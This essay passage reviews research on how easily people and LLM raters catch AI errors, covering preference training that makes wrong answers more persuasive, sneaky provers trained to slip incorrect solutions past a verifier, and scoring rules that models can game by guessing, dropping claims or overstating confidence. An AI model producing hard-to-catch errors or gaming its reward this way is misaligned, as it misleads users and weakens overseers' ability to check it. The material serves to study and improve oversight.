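The full tables provide better evidence. Averaged across the two groups of wrong answers, the raters' accuracy fell by about 2 to 8 percentage points after preference training, for both models on all four benchmarks. Their accuracy on right answers rose in every case. The raters had become more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, as more persuasive writing would make them.

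Another possible cause is that the models had stopped making the mistakes that are easiest to spot. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to show people the same wrong answers written in the style of each training stage.

The paper's summary is also more negative than its data. The balanced score rose between the base model and the released version in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13, but the summary describes verifiability as flat or worse after training. Nearly all of the increase came from raters getting better at recognising right answers.

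### Seven models compared

More accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores. These are the results on MMLU, with the same last two columns as before:

| Model | Answers right | Balanced score | Errors missed without the explanation | Errors caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 0.479 | 0.844 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 0.329 | 0.657 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
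| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 0.639 | 0.426 | 0.568 |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 0.073 | 0.198 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 0.166 | 0.353 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 0.052 | 0.275 |

The last column is the most worrying. When raters had correctly rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's answers, reading the model's explanation led them to change their verdict to "correct" 72% of the time.

The test's design may explain part of this result. Raters could reason briefly before judging an answer without its explanation, but had to judge immediately when they saw the explanation. They were also small models and may have been unable to follow the harder questions that DeepSeek-V3 still got wrong.

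The pattern has exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama4-Maverick got 90.3% right and had the highest balanced score of all seven models (0.833). The strongest models' scores on that test are also based on very few errors, because each benchmark has 200 questions and a model that is 98.5% accurate gets about three wrong.

### Nineteen students

Zhu and colleagues tested whether people judge like the LLM raters. They recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Each student judged 16 answers to MATH500 problems, half with an explanation and half without, and had up to four minutes per answer. The students couldn't use scratch paper, calculators or the web.

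The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. Those percentages match 127 and 123 correct verdicts out of 152, and a difference of four verdicts could easily be chance. The result gives no sign that explanations helped these students, but it doesn't show that explanations harmed them.

The students could often solve the problems themselves, so an explanation could add little. The LLM raters were right only 55% of the time when they had to judge an answer immediately without an explanation, and 85% of the time with one. A person asking about an unfamiliar medicine may be more like the LLM raters than the students.

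Agreement between the students and the LLM raters was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, both with explanations and without (when the raters could reason first). The paper calls this high, but it is weak on McHugh's stricter scale. All the comparisons between training stages and between models use LLM raters, so it is uncertain how well the results predict which errors people would miss.

The questions are also unlike most chatbot conversations. Each has one correct answer, whereas the ibuprofen answer makes six separate claims.

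### Two ways of rewriting explanations

Changing only the style of an explanation didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, formal wording and simpler wording, and all three lowered the balanced score on GSM8K for every model they tested. Making the model sound unsure about its least confident answers did little better than making it sound unsure about everything.

Two methods worked, and both add information without changing the final answer. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares the answer with several other attempts at the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. This raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083 in each of the six mathematics tests.

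Training had no consistent effect on how easily readers could spot errors in answers to factual questions. Arithmetic errors tend to show up when the model repeats the calculation, because other attempts reach a different number and a reader can see which step is wrong. A launch date can't be recalculated, so even if the attempts give different years, a reader can't tell from them which is right.

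The second method, "oracle-rephrase", therefore uses an outside fact-checker. It splits the explanation into claims, has a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) mark each as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and adds visible notes to the doubtful ones. The balanced score rose by 0.026 to 0.086 in all six tests on factual questions.

The "oracle" is another language model whose instructions don't include looking anything up, so it could make the same mistakes as the first model. Its "not verifiable" label covers both opinions and claims that need outside knowledge. A company with a reliable fact-checker would probably correct the answer instead of publishing it with warnings. The experiment is more useful as evidence that readers of factual answers need new information, since presenting the existing information better didn't help.

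### Obvious and elusive errors in descriptions of pictures

In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured which errors people notice in AI-written descriptions of images. They showed volunteers pictures with short descriptions, some of which had one wrong word. Five people judged each description, with 15 seconds to find any error.

The researchers called an error obvious if at least four of the five people found it, and elusive if no more than two did. Errors that three people found also counted as elusive if the typical response took more than 12 seconds. For one picture, everybody noticed that "cloudless" was wrong, but only one in five noticed that a boat was wrongly described as wooden. The median response to the boat claim took 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted it without looking closely.

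In a larger follow-up, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries different answers and gets rewards for good ones. One version of the model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B got rewards only for correct answers. The other also got a larger penalty for errors on questions that people had found hard to judge:

penalty for a wrong answer ∝ 1 − share of people who judged the original item correctly

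The penalty for a wrong answer was therefore four times as large on a question that only 20% of people had judged correctly as on one that 80% had judged correctly.

| Version | Accuracy on obvious items | Accuracy on elusive items | Remaining errors that people detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Extra penalty for elusive errors | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

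Accuracy-only training removed 58% of the errors on obvious items but only 36% of those on elusive ones. That could explain why people detected a smaller share of the remaining errors, as in the example of the 100 errors. The extra penalty removed more of the elusive errors, and the detection rate rose above its starting level.

The penalty mainly teaches the model to avoid mistakes where people are careless, so its remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people notice. The training doesn't necessarily make any particular error easier to see, because the penalty depends on how people judged the original item, not on how they would judge the model's new mistake.

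Even accuracy-only training probably reduced the number of errors people missed. The model's overall error rate on the test questions fell from 39.3% to 22.7%. If people had missed errors on those questions at the rates in the table, they would have missed about 12 per 100 answers before training, about 9 after accuracy-only training, and about 5 after training with the extra penalty.

The detection rates come from ten people judging 100 faulty descriptions per version, so they don't measure how often people would mistake a correct description for a faulty one. The people could also see the picture being described, while a chatbot user reading about a 2019 study has nothing comparable to look at.

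### What different scoring rules reward

How developers score answers affects what kind of errors a model learns to make. Most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Such tests also favour exact guesses. In the researchers' example, a model may have evidence only that a birthday is "sometime in autumn", but it must give a date such as "September 30" to earn the point.

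An exact date is easier to check than a vague one, but it also looks more reliable, so the user has less reason to check it.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and taking off points for mistakes. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect:

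expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving it loses 0.6 points on average, so the model scores better by saying "I don't know".

If a long answer is scored by the share of its claims that evidence supports, a model can raise the score by leaving out claims that might be unsupported. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%, but it would score 100% if the model kept only three of the supported claims. Replacing "A 2019 study of 4,200 patients measured the rise" with "Researchers have studied this" would also help the score, but it would give the user less to check.

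*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common failure in which models avoided errors by giving "overly brief or uninformative answers". The version rewarded for making more claims gave longer answers but had the lowest accuracy on three benchmarks.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for the share of its claims that were supported raised that share by 24.7 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts in its answers. But some of the added facts had little to do with the question, and its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. When the researchers also rewarded relevance, the answers won 54.4% of comparisons, and the share of supported claims was still 23.1 points higher than the original model's.

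These results support the worry about short answers and irrelevant facts. The evidence that such scoring makes models vaguer is more indirect, although vagueness would naturally result from using an extractor that drops vague claims without penalizing the answer.

The training method in *Think Through Uncertainty* is designed to block these shortcuts. It rejects answers that fail checks for relevance and verifiability, and subtracts 0.6 points for every claim, so a correct claim gains a net 0.4 points and an incorrect one loses 0.6. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right, which is the same incentive as a 60% confidence target. This discourages the model from adding doubtful claims, but a trivial true claim would still gain 0.4 points if it passed the relevance check.

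The same paper warns against rewarding accuracy and well-judged confidence together. As a model gets more answers right, the easiest way to increase the combined reward is to claim high confidence in everything, which would make its confidence figures useless for finding errors. The researchers therefore trained confidence first, then accuracy, and protected the confidence figures from changes during the second stage.

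### Training a model against a checker

An earlier approach made ease of checking part of the training goal. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and incorrect when it was in its "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

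The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A later one misread the question and multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then did the rest correctly and got 75.

For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers also had people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Training against the verifier kept solutions as easy to judge as they had been at the start, but the model's own accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. The researchers called this loss a "legibility tax".

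Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The pair got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the older method. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A faithful rewrite keeps the solver's wrong answers, so its value depends on making those errors easier to spot.

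A model that is good at solving problems doesn't necessarily write reasoning that is easy to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models partial reasoning from 12 larger ones and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models' reasoning tended to be somewhat less useful to the small models (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, although the third most accurate ranked first. The test used only reasoning that had led to correct answers, so it measures how easy good solutions are to follow and doesn't show whether errors are easy to spot.

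Other researchers have moved the exchange from training to the conversation, where a verifier questions the model before accepting its answer. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), if a false claim has at most a probability q of surviving each round of questions, it has at most a probability q^T of surviving T rounds. With q at 50%, five rounds would let through at most about 3% of false claims.

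That guarantee depends on a competent verifier, and according to the same paper, a language model may miss flaws when a question is near the limit of its ability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that people can misjudge a check even when someone has laid it out for them, and that earlier guarantees assumed independent rounds. If a chatbot keeps repeating the same wrong launch date for ibuprofen and the user has no outside source, q and q^5 are both close to 100%.
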